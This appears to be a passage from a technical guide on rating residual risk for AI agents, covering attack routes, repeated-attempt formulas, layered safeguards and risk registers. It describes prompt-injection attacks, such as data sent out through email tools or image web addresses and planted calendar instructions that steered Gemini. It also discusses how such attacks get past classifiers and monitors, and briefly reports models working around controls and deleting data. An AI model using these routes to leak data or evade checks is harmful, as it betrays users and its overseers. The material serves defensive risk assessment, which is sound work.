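To steal customer data, an attacker has to achieve two objectives, steering the agent and getting the data out. The container stops the agent from sending data with `curl`, but OpenClaw's email tool runs outside the container, so the agent can still email data out. The agent can also put customer data into the web address of an image in a Telegram message, and the app sends the data out when it loads the image. Because these two easy routes remain, the highest rating for getting data out is still high. It falls only when the developer both restricts who can receive email and strips suspicious web addresses from the agent's replies. The rating for steering the agent never changes, because the agent has to read customer email.

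The agent corrupts the records by mistake, without an attacker. The developer asks it to cancel unpaid bookings older than 90 days, and it writes a database command that omits the "unpaid" condition and so cancels paid bookings too. Van hamme and colleagues rate such a mistake as moderately likely and its execution as highly likely, so the lower rating gives 2 × 3 = 6. A read-only role makes execution unlikely, which gives 1 × 3 = 3. The role also prevents the agent from making the cancellations the developer wanted, so someone else has to make them.

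The score of 6 before controls assumes a high impact. The paper's impact table rates accidental corruption of the database as moderate and deliberate corruption as high, and the paper gives each outcome the highest rating from any source. With the moderate rating, controls would reduce the score from 4 to 2 instead of from 6 to 3.

In the overload case, text on a competitor's web page causes the agent to run a query that pairs every booking with every other booking, which uses up the database's capacity. A time limit on queries, a check on their estimated cost and a cap on connections lower the score. A container wouldn't help because the agent needs access to the database for its work.

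Taking the highest rating and then the lowest is only an approximation, because the first step underestimates likelihood and the second overestimates it. If an objective has three independent routes, each with a 30% chance of success, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%, but the method keeps the rating for 30%. If an outcome needs two independent objectives with a 50% chance each, both succeed only 25% of the time, but the method keeps the rating for 50%. Van hamme and colleagues acknowledge that their rule may underestimate risk when several moderate routes interact, and they recommend looking at the full set of routes as well as the easiest one.

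### What a "low" rating leaves out

The read-only role blocks every write made through that database account, so it is an enforced control against record corruption. Output cleaning depends on recognising customer data, and it may miss data that an attacker has encoded in a web address. The query time limit may be weaker still, because PostgreSQL, the database in this example, lets an ordinary session change its own time limit. An agent with direct access could therefore remove it. All three controls contribute to a "low" rating and a final score of 3.

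The scale also has no zero. A high-impact outcome can't score below 3, even if an enforced control blocks every known route.

The example agent has the same problem. Suppose the company rates reading and sending the data as high in the agent's tree for leaked customer data. Among the causes that could start a disclosure, it rates planted text as low because the model usually resists it, and hostile packages as moderate because nobody vets them. The highest rating for that objective is then moderate, and the overall score is 2 × 3 = 6.

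Vetting packages could reduce that objective's rating to low and the score to 3. Removing every copy of customer data that the agent can read would also give a score of 3, but it would eliminate the risk of a package stealing those records. Vetting only reduces that risk, because a reviewer can miss a hostile package. A team that compares only the scores would see no reason to prefer removal.

Recording attempts separately from successes avoids this confusion. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026), a test of four coding agents, records both for requests that its rules forbid. With a gate in place, agents made such requests in five of 90 steps, and the gate denied them all. With neutral instructions and no gate, agents broke the rules in four of 60 runs. Both results could be rated "low", but the gate would still stop the requests if a new model made them ten times as often.

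### Repeated attempts

If each of *n* independent attempts succeeds with probability *p*, then:

chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If each independent attempt has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success passes 50% at the 69th attempt and reaches 63% at the 100th. When the number of attempts *n* multiplied by the chance per attempt *p* is small, the overall chance is close to that product, so ten attempts at 0.1% each give about a 1% chance.

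Published tests show how well the formula works. The table uses figures reported by Schneier and VentureBeat, older figures from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, and figures for attacks on browser agents from *BrowseSafe++* (2026). In the browser tests, the attacker began with a fixed injection and could revise it, with up to 64 attempts in total.

| Target | One attempt | Number of attempts | Formula | Measured |
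|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 15 | 3% | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 15 | 38% | 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, graphical interface | 17.8% | 200 | Nearly 100% | 78.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5, revised attacks | 2.05% | 64 | 73% | 30.66% |
| GPT-5.5, revised attacks | 0.49% | 64 | 27% | 65.23% |

In most rows the formula overestimates, probably because it assumes every scenario has the average success rate. Suppose one scenario in ten has a 31% chance of success per attempt and the other nine have no chance. The average is 3.1%, as for Sol, but after 15 attempts the attacker has succeeded in about 10% of scenarios, and more attempts will barely raise that share.

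Results from *LLMail-Inject* (2025), a contest in attacking an email assistant, also contradict the assumption that every attempt has the same chance of success. Teams that eventually got past a text classifier made an average of 89 submissions before their first success, with a standard deviation of 426. With a constant chance, the standard deviation would also be about 89. Some teams evidently had a much better method or an easier target.

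The GPT-5.5 row has the opposite error. The original injections almost never worked, but an attacker who learned from each response succeeded on about two-thirds of tasks, so the success rate of the first attempt was a poor guide to later ones. The attacker's skill also matters. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) found that Google's Gemini 4 Argon withstood 150 attempts by weaker automated attackers in every scenario. Against the strongest attacker, it withstood 150 attempts in 87% of scenarios and up to 320 attempts in 66%.

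A team should therefore use results from tests in which an adaptive attacker made many attempts, if such results exist for its model and type of work, and otherwise use the formula. The formula is more reasonable for accidents than for attacks, because attackers revise their attempts to get past the controls.

### Two layers of defence

Suppose a classifier misses 17% of dangerous commands and a second check misses 10%. If their misses are independent, 0.17 × 0.10 = 1.7% of dangerous commands get past both. If every command that the second check misses also gets past the classifier, 10% get past both, and the classifier catches nothing that the second check doesn't.

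Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the formula for cases in between:

joint miss rate = *p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two miss rates, and *ρ* is the correlation between the misses. With rates of 17% and 10%, a correlation of 0.3 gives a joint miss rate of 5.1%, three times the 1.7% expected if the misses were independent. The correlation can't exceed about 0.74 because the two checks miss different numbers of commands, and at that value the joint miss rate is 10%.

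Yang (2026) measured such overlaps in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, using 560 agent actions that a safeguard should have blocked. One layer was a set of 174 fixed rules that match patterns in the text of an action. The others were AI models acting as judges.

| Pair | Separate miss rates | Joint rate if independent | Measured joint rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules and an AI judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |
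| Two AI judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |

The rules and the judge mostly missed different actions, while the two judges tended to miss the same ones. Using judges from different companies helped little. A second AI judge is therefore likely to add much less protection than its accuracy suggests.

Improving a layer can also be wasted effort. When Yang added rules for cloud commands, the rule layer's own miss rate fell by about a fifth, but the new rules caught nothing that a panel of three judges had missed. The rules also missed 53% of dangerous actions in a collection they weren't written for, mostly cloud and build-system commands. On another team's collection of risky code, the rules' and judges' misses overlapped considerably more than in the table.

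In Anthropic's experiment on human approval, paid testers and auto mode missed 110 of the same commands. About 100 would be expected if their misses were independent, so the two checks were close to independent, but the testers missed too much to be a useful backup.

Yang's tests did not include an attacker who adapted to the safeguards. Such an attacker can look for something that both layers will miss, so a figure that assumes the layers fail independently is a poor basis for planning. Alotaibi and Ahmed attacked a stack of seven safeguards around small chat models. Wherever they had enough data to compare, the stack let through more attacks than they had calculated from testing its layers separately, so it is better to test the whole stack than to multiply the results for each layer.

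### A yearly estimate for the example agent

Suppose ten engineers each run the example agent and use Claude Code's auto mode to check its commands. Anthropic says permission prompts require developers to make dozens or hundreds of decisions a day. If auto mode checks 100 commands per engineer per day, it checks 220,000 commands a year for the team, assuming 220 working days.

The company also has to assume how many of those commands go dangerously beyond what the engineer authorised. One in 10,000 is a guess, but it isn't wildly different from what Anthropic found when it monitored its own staff's usage, where Mythos 5.1 worked around controls in fewer than 0.01% of completions. For the classifier's miss rate, the company can use the 17% that Anthropic measured on real overreach.

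missed commands = 220,000 × 0.0001 × 0.17 ≈ 3.7 a year

For a single engineer, the figure is 0.37, or one missed command about every two years and eight months.

Enforced controls can still limit the harm from a dangerous command that the classifier misses. Suppose that 12 of the 22 dangerous commands target things the agent can't reach, such as the production database or other repositories, six would damage files in the project folder, and four would delete or break staging. The classifier would then miss an average of 4 × 0.17 ≈ 0.7 staging commands a year, and the chance of missing at least one is 1 − 0.83⁴, or about 53%. The company should expect to restore staging from the nightly copy roughly every other year. If that takes half a day's work, it may be acceptable in return for an agent that can fix deployments.

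The company could replace its guess with a count from its own logs, but someone would have to review the blocked commands, or a random sample of them, to find the correct blocks. Most blocks are mistakes. Auto mode wrongly blocks 0.4% of ordinary actions, or about 880 a year for this team, compared with about 18 correct blocks. Each correct block implies 0.17 ÷ 0.83 ≈ 0.2 misses, so 18 correct blocks imply 3.7 misses.

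A team can sensibly choose between some controls without knowing how many dangerous commands its agents issue. Anthropic's fast classifier misses 6.6% of overreach when used alone, compared with 17% when the slower check is added. Using it alone would cut the team's misses by about 60%, whether the agents issue two dangerous commands a year or 200, but it would wrongly block 18,700 commands, or 8.5 per engineer per day.

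### Ranges instead of single figures

The estimate of 3.7 looks more precise than it is. Using a low and a high value for each uncertain input gives a range that better reflects the uncertainty.

| Input or result | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous commands | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Classifier's miss rate | 9% | 17% | 30% |
| Missed commands a year | 0.2 | 3.7 | 66 |

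The range for the miss rate comes from the small sample of 52 actions. The range for dangerous commands is a judgement and accounts for most of the uncertainty. The two inputs are unlikely to both be at the same extreme, but even allowing for that, the result narrows only to about 0.3 to 40. Measuring the classifier more accurately would hardly help, but a few months of reviewed logs could narrow the range considerably.

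These limits cover chance variation in the sample but not the unnoticed overreach missing from it, so the true miss rate could be above 30%. A new classifier or model would also make the figures outdated. For example, in its system card for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic describes the model as its most robust to date on an external prompt-injection benchmark, so the July results in the earlier table are no longer the latest. An estimate should include the model version it covers.

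A failure rate estimated from a test with no failures also needs a range. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of no failures in *n* independent tests is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. That chance drops to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*, so 3/*n* is a rough upper limit on the failure rate. None of the 720 attacks in the Trajectory Labs evaluation of auto mode succeeded, so the limit there seems to be 3/720, or about 0.4%.

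However, those attacks were 72 scenarios repeated ten times each. If a model nearly always responds to the same scenario in the same way, the evaluation amounts to only 72 independent tests, and the limit rises to about 4%. A reasonable range would run from zero to somewhere between the two limits, and would apply only to attacks like those tested.

For two layers, a practical range for the combined miss rate runs from the figure that assumes they fail independently to the smaller of their individual miss rates, or 1.7% to 10% in the earlier example. The true rate could be below 1.7% if each layer is good at catching what the other misses, but a team shouldn't count on that without testing the layers together.

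### Estimating the failure of an enforced control

The repeated-attempts formula doesn't suit enforced controls. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar, 2026) compares a warning in the model's prompt with a monitor that limits each task to the actions the user's request requires. It measures how often a small open-weights model followed planted instructions, then uses those rates to simulate an attacker who knows the most effective wording.

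| Defence | 1 attempt | 3 attempts | 10 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning in the prompt | 45.4% | 82.7% | 99.5% |
| Monitor outside the model | 4.2% | 6.8% | 7.7% |

The monitor's figure levels off at 7.7%, or one task out of 13. In that task, the agent has permission to write a report, and the monitor can't detect that the attacker's version is false. With more attempts, the attacker is more likely to find this gap but doesn't find others.

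In a separate test, a larger model tried to carry out the attacker's instruction in 84% of attacks, and the monitor again let 7.7% of attacks through. When the test simulated a model that the attacker fully controlled, the monitor let through 23.1%, or three tasks in 13. Those three tasks are a better basis for a worst-case plan, because the monitor's rules allow the harm in each.

A team can apply the same reasoning to the assumptions behind an enforced control. The example agent is kept from deleting the production database with a stray password by two things. No such password is in the project folder, and the database refuses connections from the laptop and staging. Suppose each assumption has a 5% chance of being false at some point in the year. If those chances are independent, the probability that both fail in the same year is 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25%. If one careless change could break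 both, such as an engineer opening the database for debugging and saving the password in the project, the probability could be as high as 5%.

These percentages describe how uncertain the company is about its own setup, so testing the setup, for example by trying to connect from staging, is more useful than refining the percentages. Such a test can't rule out an unknown flaw in the software, and flaws are common. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (2026) examines 470 security advisories for that one platform, including some at its container boundary. It attributes the failures partly to policy enforcement being scattered across the platform's parts, which is a reason to doubt that flaws in different layers are independent.

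The calculation leaves out any route that isn't listed. Before the company found the path through its build server, it could have calculated a 0.25% risk of losing the production database. Both assumptions behind that figure could have held all year, and a hostile package could still have deleted the database through the server.

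## Residual-risk tables: columns, severity and sign-off

An estimate such as a 53% yearly chance of losing the staging database is only useful if someone decides whether to accept that risk. Organisations usually record these decisions in a residual-risk table, also called a risk register. The table has one row for each failure that could still happen with the controls in place.

A manager can use the table before deployment to decide whether the agent may run. The team can use it later to choose what to fix next, and after an accident, an investigator can use it to find out who knew about the risk and accepted it. Ratings alone are enough for choosing what to fix next, but the other two uses also need the assumptions behind each rating and the name of the person who accepted the risk.

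### The usual columns

Most tables have columns for the threat, its mitigation, likelihood, severity, the residual rating and an owner. Vague entries can make all six useless, as in these examples for the loss of the staging database.

| Column | Vague entry | Useful entry |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | Agent misbehaves | The agent deletes the staging database |
| Mitigation | Guardrails | Auto mode checks commands; the company copies the database every night |
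| Likelihood | Medium | About 53% a year for a team of ten |
| Severity | Medium | Half a day to restore; up to a day of test data lost |
| Residual rating | Low | Within the company's limit of two such losses a year |
| Owner | Security team | The engineering manager, by name |

*MAESTRO Threat Modeling Process* adds columns for inherent risk, how effective each mitigation is and whether it is in place. If a team can't inspect the code behind a mitigation, it should treat the mitigation as merely planned unless the vendor or an outside auditor provides evidence. The example company can check that its production database refuses connections from staging, but it has to rely on published tests for Claude Code's classifier because it can't inspect it.

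The playbook also records whether the company has decided to mitigate, accept, transfer or defer each risk. Accepting a risk requires a business reason, and deferring one requires a date and temporary controls. Insurance is one way to transfer a risk, but it only covers the company's costs and doesn't get leaked customer data back.

"Mitigated" can describe both a risk that a network rule blocks and one that a classifier usually catches. A table for an agent therefore also needs a column that classes each risk as protected, reduced or unprotected.

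### Anchoring severity

Two people who rate a failure "severe" may mean very different things unless the scale defines the word. *Invitation Is All You Need!* (Nassi, Cohen and Yair, 2025), a study of attacks on Google's Gemini assistants, defines its ratings. It adapts a method from a car cybersecurity standard and uses a scale written for private individuals.

| Rating | Money lost | Effort to undo | Physical or mental harm | Loss of privacy |
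|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negligible | None | None needed | None | None |
| Minor | Under $100 | Easy | Slight distress | Non-sensitive data |
| Moderate | Under $1,000 | Some effort | Significant distress, or a boiler turned on | Approximate location |
| Severe | Under $10,000 | Significant effort | An opened window that could let in a burglar | Calendar entries |
| Critical | Over $10,000 | A lost capability, such as control of an account | Danger to life | Emails, passwords or live video |

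A failure's severity is the highest of its four ratings, because averaging them would let low ratings offset a critical one. For example, if an attacker makes the assistant open the windows of someone's flat, the victim loses no money and can easily close them, but the failure is still critical because someone could photograph the resident inside.

A company needs different anchors, since a loss of $10,000 could ruin a person's year but barely affect a business. The example company might use this scale, with amounts set by its finance director:

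| Rating | Money lost | Time to recover | Harm to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Under $1,000 | Under an hour | None |
| Moderate | $1,000 to $20,000 | Up to a working day | Inconvenience to staff |
| Serious | $20,000 to $500,000 | Up to a week | Customers lose the service for a time |
| Critical | Over $500,000 | Longer, or never | Customers' private data leaks, or someone is hurt |

The last column matters even for coding agents, since some of claude-sandbox's users work beside laboratory machinery.

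Controls can change severity as well as likelihood. If the agent deletes the production database and the company has a backup from the previous night, the company is interrupted for some hours and loses up to a day of records, so the severity is "serious". Without a backup, the company never recovers the data, so the severity is "critical". The row should name the backup, because the lower rating is wrong if the backup doesn't work.

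### The Gemini assistants, before and after

Nassi and colleagues planted instructions in the titles of calendar invitations and emails. When the user asked Gemini about upcoming events and then thanked it, the assistant followed the instructions. In demonstrations on their own accounts, the researchers made it open windows, turn on a boiler, stream video of the user through Zoom and send the subject of an email to an outside server.

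They rated 14 outcomes. Four were critical, two very high and four high. They then rated the same outcomes assuming Google had adopted a set of mitigations, and none was rated above medium.

The severities stayed the same, so the whole improvement came from lower likelihood ratings. Each rating is the average of six factors scored from 0 to 3, with higher scores for easier attacks.

| Factor | Before | After |
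|---|---|---|
| Equipment | 3: a laptop | 1: a cluster of specialised processors |
| Expertise | 2: a computing degree | 1: a doctorate in AI |
| Opportunity | 3: any time | 3: any time |
| Knowledge of the target | 2: the user's email address | 0: the workings of the assistant's defences |
| Preparation | 3: under a day | 0: several months |
| What the user must do | 2: make an ordinary request | 2: make an ordinary request |
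| Average | 2.5: very likely | 1.17: unlikely |

Working attacks support the "before" scores, but the "after" scores are the researchers' judgement of what an attacker would need. The researchers did not repeat the attacks against a protected assistant. They proposed the mitigations themselves, such as isolating one part of the assistant from another and comparing its behaviour with and without outside data. Google told them that it had deployed additional user confirmations, stricter handling of web addresses and classifiers that detect injections. It said internal tests had validated these defences, but it gave no success rates.

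A small change in scoring would also alter the result. "Unlikely" covers averages below 1.2, and this one is 1.17. One more point on any factor would raise the average to 8 ÷ 6 = 1.33, or "moderately likely", and the six outcomes now rated medium would become high. The equipment score is particularly doubtful. Human participants beat every defence they faced in the contest that Nasr, Carlini and colleagues ran, which suggests that attackers can often manage without a cluster of processors. If a laptop were enough, the average would be 1.5.

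The five types of attack also get identical scores after mitigation, even though all five proposed mitigations apply to attacks that launch other apps and only one applies to attacks that misuse a tool the user has already called. One mitigation is unlikely to make an attack exactly as hard as five do.

The "after" ratings are therefore best treated as a target. Google could test them by running repeated, adaptive attacks on the protected assistant and recording how often they succeed. Nassi and colleagues also recommend letting users reverse the assistant's actions, but they left this out of the "after" ratings because it doesn't prevent the attack. It could still reduce the severity of some outcomes, for example by letting users close the windows again with a button.

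### Microsoft's flat list

Microsoft's threat model for its Agent Governance Toolkit lists nine residual risks but gives no severity, likelihood or owner for any of them. One is that people may approve unsafe actions under time pressure. Another is that the toolkit doesn't revoke credentials an agent keeps from earlier tasks, so the agent may have more access than its current task needs. The last is that some versions of the toolkit begin agent identifiers with `did:mesh:` and others with `did:agentmesh:`.

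A leftover credential could let an agent delete a database. The naming mismatch looks like a minor coding fix but could also be serious, because a rule that forbids an action to agents with one prefix may miss agents with the other. A company that uses only the Python version can ignore the mismatch, but a company that mixes versions should test its rules against both prefixes.

The list also includes items that are really limits on the product's scope. For example, the toolkit doesn't govern physical machinery, which matters a lot in a factory but not to the example company.

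Microsoft could separate defects it plans to fix from limits that will remain, and state the worst plausible result of each. It can't be expected to fill in every missing column, because it doesn't know who its customers employ or what their agents can reach. The list is a useful source of rows for a customer's own table, but a manager couldn't use it as it stands to approve a deployment.

### Singapore's graded controls

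*With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (Khoo, Foo and Lee, 2025) presents a more structured register, the Agentic Risk and Capability Framework. Khoo and Foo of GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency, developed it with Lee, a university colleague. Each risk in the register has a source in the system, a way of failing and a resulting harm. The ways of failing include the agent's own errors as well as outside manipulation, so the register covers mistaken deletions as well as attacks.

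The framework links every risk to controls at three levels. Level 0 controls are mandatory, teams should adopt or adapt Level 1 controls, and Level 2 controls are recommended for high-risk systems. A company rates each risk's impact and likelihood from 1 to 5, and applies the controls to risks that reach its thresholds for both.

Khoo and colleagues assess a hypothetical coding agent that builds web apps and deploys them to staging. They rate the deletion of files or database tables 3 for impact, because the agent never touches production, and 4 for likelihood, citing the Replit deletion. The imaginary company's threshold is 3 for both, so the risk needs controls. Recommended controls include versioning or recoverable deletion for stored files (Level 0) and human approval of destructive changes (Level 1).

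These levels show how strongly the framework recommends a control, not how reliably it works. Level 0 includes running the agent's code in an isolated environment with the network off by default, which can be an enforced control. It also includes a deny-list of commands, which an agent can get around by wording a command differently. A team that adopts every Level 0 control still has to work out which failures are protected.

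The thresholds can remove important rows. With a threshold of 3 for both ratings, a failure with an impact of 5 and a likelihood of 2 needs no controls. The loss of a production database through a forgotten password could easily get those ratings.

A risk table can also leave out existing controls. In another example, Khoo and colleagues rate the likelihood of a compromised model in a research agent at 1 because the system uses verified models from trusted providers. Using such models is itself a Level 0 control for this risk. The low rating takes the risk off the list of risks that need controls, so someone who later switches to a cheaper model from an unknown provider might not realise that the rating depended on the old one. The example agent's table avoids this by stating the control and its assumption in every row, even when the likelihood is low.

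Khoo and colleagues tell companies to assess residual risk after applying the controls and to add more controls if that risk is unacceptable. They warn about filters that fail against new attacks and about harm from combinations of capabilities. But their worked examples stop after identifying the relevant risks and controls, so they don't show how to rate the residual risk.

### Who accepts the risk

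The main standards differ on whether one person decides for the whole system which risk ratings are acceptable, or each risk has its own owner who decides.

US federal agencies follow NIST's *Risk Management Framework for Information Systems and Organizations* (2018), which gives the decision to a senior "authorising official". CSF Tools' *CA-6*, a copy of the relevant control from NIST's catalogue, requires this official to authorise a system before it starts operating. The official must also accept any controls the system inherits from the rest of the organisation, which for the example agent would include the company-wide cloud rules. The organisation then renews the authorisation at an interval it sets.

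According to NIST's FAQ on this step, the 2018 revision split responding to the risk, deciding whether to authorise the system and reporting that decision into separate tasks. Separating the response from the decision is useful in a table too, because an engineer can recommend a response such as "restore from backup" before anyone has agreed to the interruption.

ISO/IEC 27005, *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2022), assigns risks to individual owners. The organisation sets its criteria for acceptable risk before it assesses any risks, and identifies owners as it identifies the risks. The owners later approve the treatment plan, and the organisation then decides whether to accept the residual risk. According to *ISO/IEC 27005:2022 Main Changes and Implications*, from the certification body PECB, earlier editions treated acceptance as a separate stage, while this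 one makes it a decision point. Setting the criteria first makes it harder for a team to loosen them later so that its agent passes.

Under paragraph 5 of *Article 9* of the European Union's AI Act, the residual risk from each hazard in a high-risk AI system must be judged acceptable, and so must the system's overall residual risk. The provider has to eliminate or reduce risks through design as far as technically feasible, control those it can't eliminate, and give users the information and any training they need. The paragraph doesn't define "acceptable" or specify who makes the judgement.

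These rules don't apply yet. The European Union has amended the dates through a law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI:

| High-risk system | Article 9 applies from |
|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as hiring | 2 December 2027 |
| Products, or safety components of products, covered by the laws in Annex I | 2 August 2028 |

Systems already on the market by the relevant date are covered only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not the design changes. An agent that fixes bugs in ordinary business software is unlikely to count as high-risk, so the example company probably has no duty under Article 9.

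The company would still do well to borrow the two-part test, because acceptable risks can add up to an unacceptable total. If a table lists seven independent failures, each with a 5% chance of happening in a year, the chance of at least one that year is 1 − 0.95⁷, or about 30%. Seven owners could each reasonably accept their own risk without anyone having accepted the combined risk.

The MAESTRO playbook recommends choosing owners from both business and technical staff. An owner should have the authority to stop the agent or pay for a better control. The engineer who uses the agent is a poor choice for most rows, because the engineer benefits from broad access while customers or other teams bear much of the harm.

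The playbook also sets review intervals, from monthly for critical risks to yearly for low ones. These are too long for rows that depend on a model's behaviour. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5 three weeks apart, and they behaved very differently in Anthropic's sandbox tests. A table for an agent should also list the events that trigger an immediate review, as the playbook recommends for accepted risks.

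### The example agent's table

Suppose ten engineers at the company use the example agent with auto mode on. The company has fixed its build server so that only approved code receives the production credential, but it still copies customer records into staging, and nobody vets packages.

Before rating anything, the company set two limits. It won't accept the risk of a critical failure by any route that no control addresses, and it will accept moderate failures only if it expects no more than two a year. The table gives job titles, but the company's own copy would also include each person's name and the date of their decision.

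| Failure | Class | Control and assumption | Evidence | Severity | Remaining likelihood | Owner | Event that forces a review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer data leaves the company | Reduced through the model; unprotected through a package | Model training and auto mode; neither stops package code that is already running | Published injection tests; nothing on packages | Critical | Unknown | Chief operating officer | Any proposal to run the agent with customer data in staging |
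| A back door reaches the main branch | Reduced | Model training; the second reviewer notices the back door | Published injection tests; no figures for reviewers | Critical | Low, but a guess | Head of engineering | New model; change to the merge rules |
| The agent deletes production with a stray password | Protected | No password in the project; the database refuses the laptop and staging; the nightly copy works | Test connections failed; test restore worked | Serious | 0.25% to 5% a year, from assumed figures | Head of operations | Change to the database's network rules; a test connection succeeds |
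| A changed script deletes production through the build server | Reduced | Only approved code gets the credential; the reviewer notices the script; the nightly copy works | An unapproved test job got no credential; test restore worked | Serious | Low, but a guess | Head of operations | Change to the build server or merge rules |
| The agent deletes staging | Reduced | Auto mode catches most attempts; the nightly copy works | Classifier missed 17% of 52 real actions; test restore worked | Moderate | About 53% a year | Engineering manager | Second restore in 12 months; new model or classifier |
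| The agent runs up a cloud bill | Protected above $480 a day; reduced below | The quota allows 20 servers at $1 an hour; the role can't create other paid resources | A request for a 21st server failed | Moderate: $1,440 over a three-day weekend | Unknown | Finance director | Higher quota; new paid service |
| A package steals the source code | Unprotected | None | None | Serious | Unknown | Chief technology officer | Report of a hostile package that the company uses |

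#### Deleting staging

The agent needs permission to delete things in staging, so the company can reduce this risk but not eliminate it. The nightly copy keeps the severity moderate. If a restore takes half a day and all ten engineers have to wait, they lose a total of five working days per deletion.

The 53% came from an estimated average of about 0.7 deletions a year, or 3.5 lost working days. With the earlier range for missed commands, the estimate runs from 0.05 to 7 deletions a year. The central estimate is within the company's limit of two, but the top of the range is well above it.

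The engineering manager can still reasonably accept the risk. The team that benefits from faster repairs is also the one that would lose an afternoon, and the company will soon find out if the estimate is too low. If the estimate is right, two or more deletions will happen in only about one year in seven, so a second restore within 12 months is a good reason to review the risk, although it could be bad luck. The manager could then switch to a stricter classifier setting, if one is available, or remove the agent's delete permission.

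#### Leaking customer data

This failure is critical because the company can't recover leaked customer data. The row has two classes because the model's training and auto mode don't stop a hostile package from sending the records out itself.

The likelihood is "unknown" because the published tests measure how models respond to planted text and provide no evidence about packages. The lack of incidents so far is not enough evidence to enter "low".

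The risk in this row exceeds the company's limits, so the chief operating officer refuses to accept it and the agent can't start work. Vetting packages would only reduce the risk, and blocking the open web would leave other ways for the records to get out, so the company decides to replace the customer records in staging with invented ones. This makes its tests less realistic, because invented records may not include the unusual cases that break software.

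The revised row classes the risk as protected, on the assumption that no real records remain in staging, its logs or the project folder. The evidence is a search of all three places. The severity remains critical because the harm would be just as bad if the assumption were false. The row must now be reviewed if anyone copies production data into staging, which a developer might do to reproduce a customer's bug.

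Once the owners have decided on their rows, the chief executive still has to approve the whole deployment. Two rows depend on the same second reviewer to notice a back door in the code and a script that would delete production. If that reviewer approves changes without reading them, both protections fail, so before signing, the chief executive should find out how carefully the reviewer checks changes.

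## Where residual-risk tables mislead

A residual-risk table can be complete, with a named owner for every risk, and still lead a manager to the wrong decision. One cause is ranking risks with words such as "medium" and "high", a practice that predates AI agents. Two other causes are more specific to agents. Their controls often depend on the same few components, and their models change faster than most companies update their tables.

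### Four rows in OpenClaw's register

The agent platform OpenClaw publishes a draft threat model with a risk matrix, which combines a likelihood rating and an impact rating into one risk level. Each level comes with a priority, from P0 (immediate) to P2 (medium-term). Two pairs of rows are hard to explain:

| Threat | Likelihood | Impact | Risk level | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A hostile skill collects credentials | Medium | Critical | Critical | P0 |
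| An attacker runs commands through the agent | Medium | Critical | High | P1 |
| Someone floods the agent with requests | High | Medium | High | P1 |
| A hostile skill gets past moderation | High | Medium | Medium | P2 |

A skill is an extension that users download, often from OpenClaw's own marketplace, which scans for hostile ones.

The first two threats have the same ratings but different levels, and so do the last two. No fixed rule for combining likelihood with impact could produce these results. Whoever set the levels either considered something else or made a mistake, and the matrix doesn't include the reasons.

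Existing controls could explain the first pair. OpenClaw's *Collection and exfiltration (AML.TA0009, AML.TA0010)* rates the residual risk of credential theft as critical because skills run with the agent's privileges and no sandbox contains them. According to the threat model, the agent's own commands go through a sandbox or an approval step. The likelihood and impact columns might therefore describe each threat before controls, while the level describes the risk that remains. In the second pair, a flood of requests does harm at once, but a skill that gets past moderation harms nobody until it takes some further action.

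These are guesses, and a user deciding whether to run OpenClaw needs to know if they are right. If the levels already take controls into account, "High" for running commands is a residual rating that depends on the sandbox being on. If they don't, "High" is the risk to an unprotected user, and the risk with the controls on may be lower.

A column giving the reason for each risk level would remove the doubt. OpenClaw already gives such reasons on its pages about individual threats. For example, it rates the residual risk of unauthorised messages as medium because "gating may be bypassed". The project could also publish a rule for combining the ratings and mark every exception.

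OpenClaw's matrix also rates only 13 of the 22 threats in its catalogue. The nine missing threats include unauthorised messages and one for which the project already recommends a fix. Readers can't spot these omissions from the matrix alone, but they can find them in a few minutes by comparing its rows with the catalogue.

### How a smaller risk can rank higher

A matrix with a fixed rule can still put risks in the wrong order. The example company's "serious" rating covers losses from $20,000 to $500,000. Suppose the company also calls a yearly likelihood below 10% "low" and one from 10% to 50% "medium", and then rates these two failures:

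| Failure | Chance per year | Loss | Ratings | Average loss per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9% | $450,000 | Low, serious | $40,500 |
| B | 12% | $25,000 | Medium, serious | $3,000 |

The table ranks failure B, a 12% chance of losing $25,000, above failure A, a 9% chance of losing $450,000, although A's expected loss is 13.5 times as large. Both failures are rated correctly. The ranking is wrong because the table puts the two losses in the same band and the two probabilities in different bands.

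Risk analysts call the first of these effects range compression. BCS, the British professional body for computing, points out that if each band on both scales is ten times as high as the one below, a single cell covers risks that differ by a factor of 100. In this example, likelihoods in the "medium, serious" cell differ by up to a factor of 5 and losses by up to a factor of 25, so two risks in that cell can differ by a factor of 125.

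Tony Cox made the general case against risk matrices in his 2008 article, *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* In a passage quoted in Eight to Late's *On the limitations of scoring methods for risk analysis* (2009), he wrote that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, perhaps less than 10%.

A residual-risk table can rank risks worse than guessing would if the more harmful failures are also the less likely ones. For example, a simple matrix might split likelihood at 50% and loss at $500,000. It rates a risk "low" if both values fall in the lower band, and "medium" if only one does.

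| Failure | Chance per year | Loss | Rating | Average loss per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 40% | $350,000 | Low | $140,000 |
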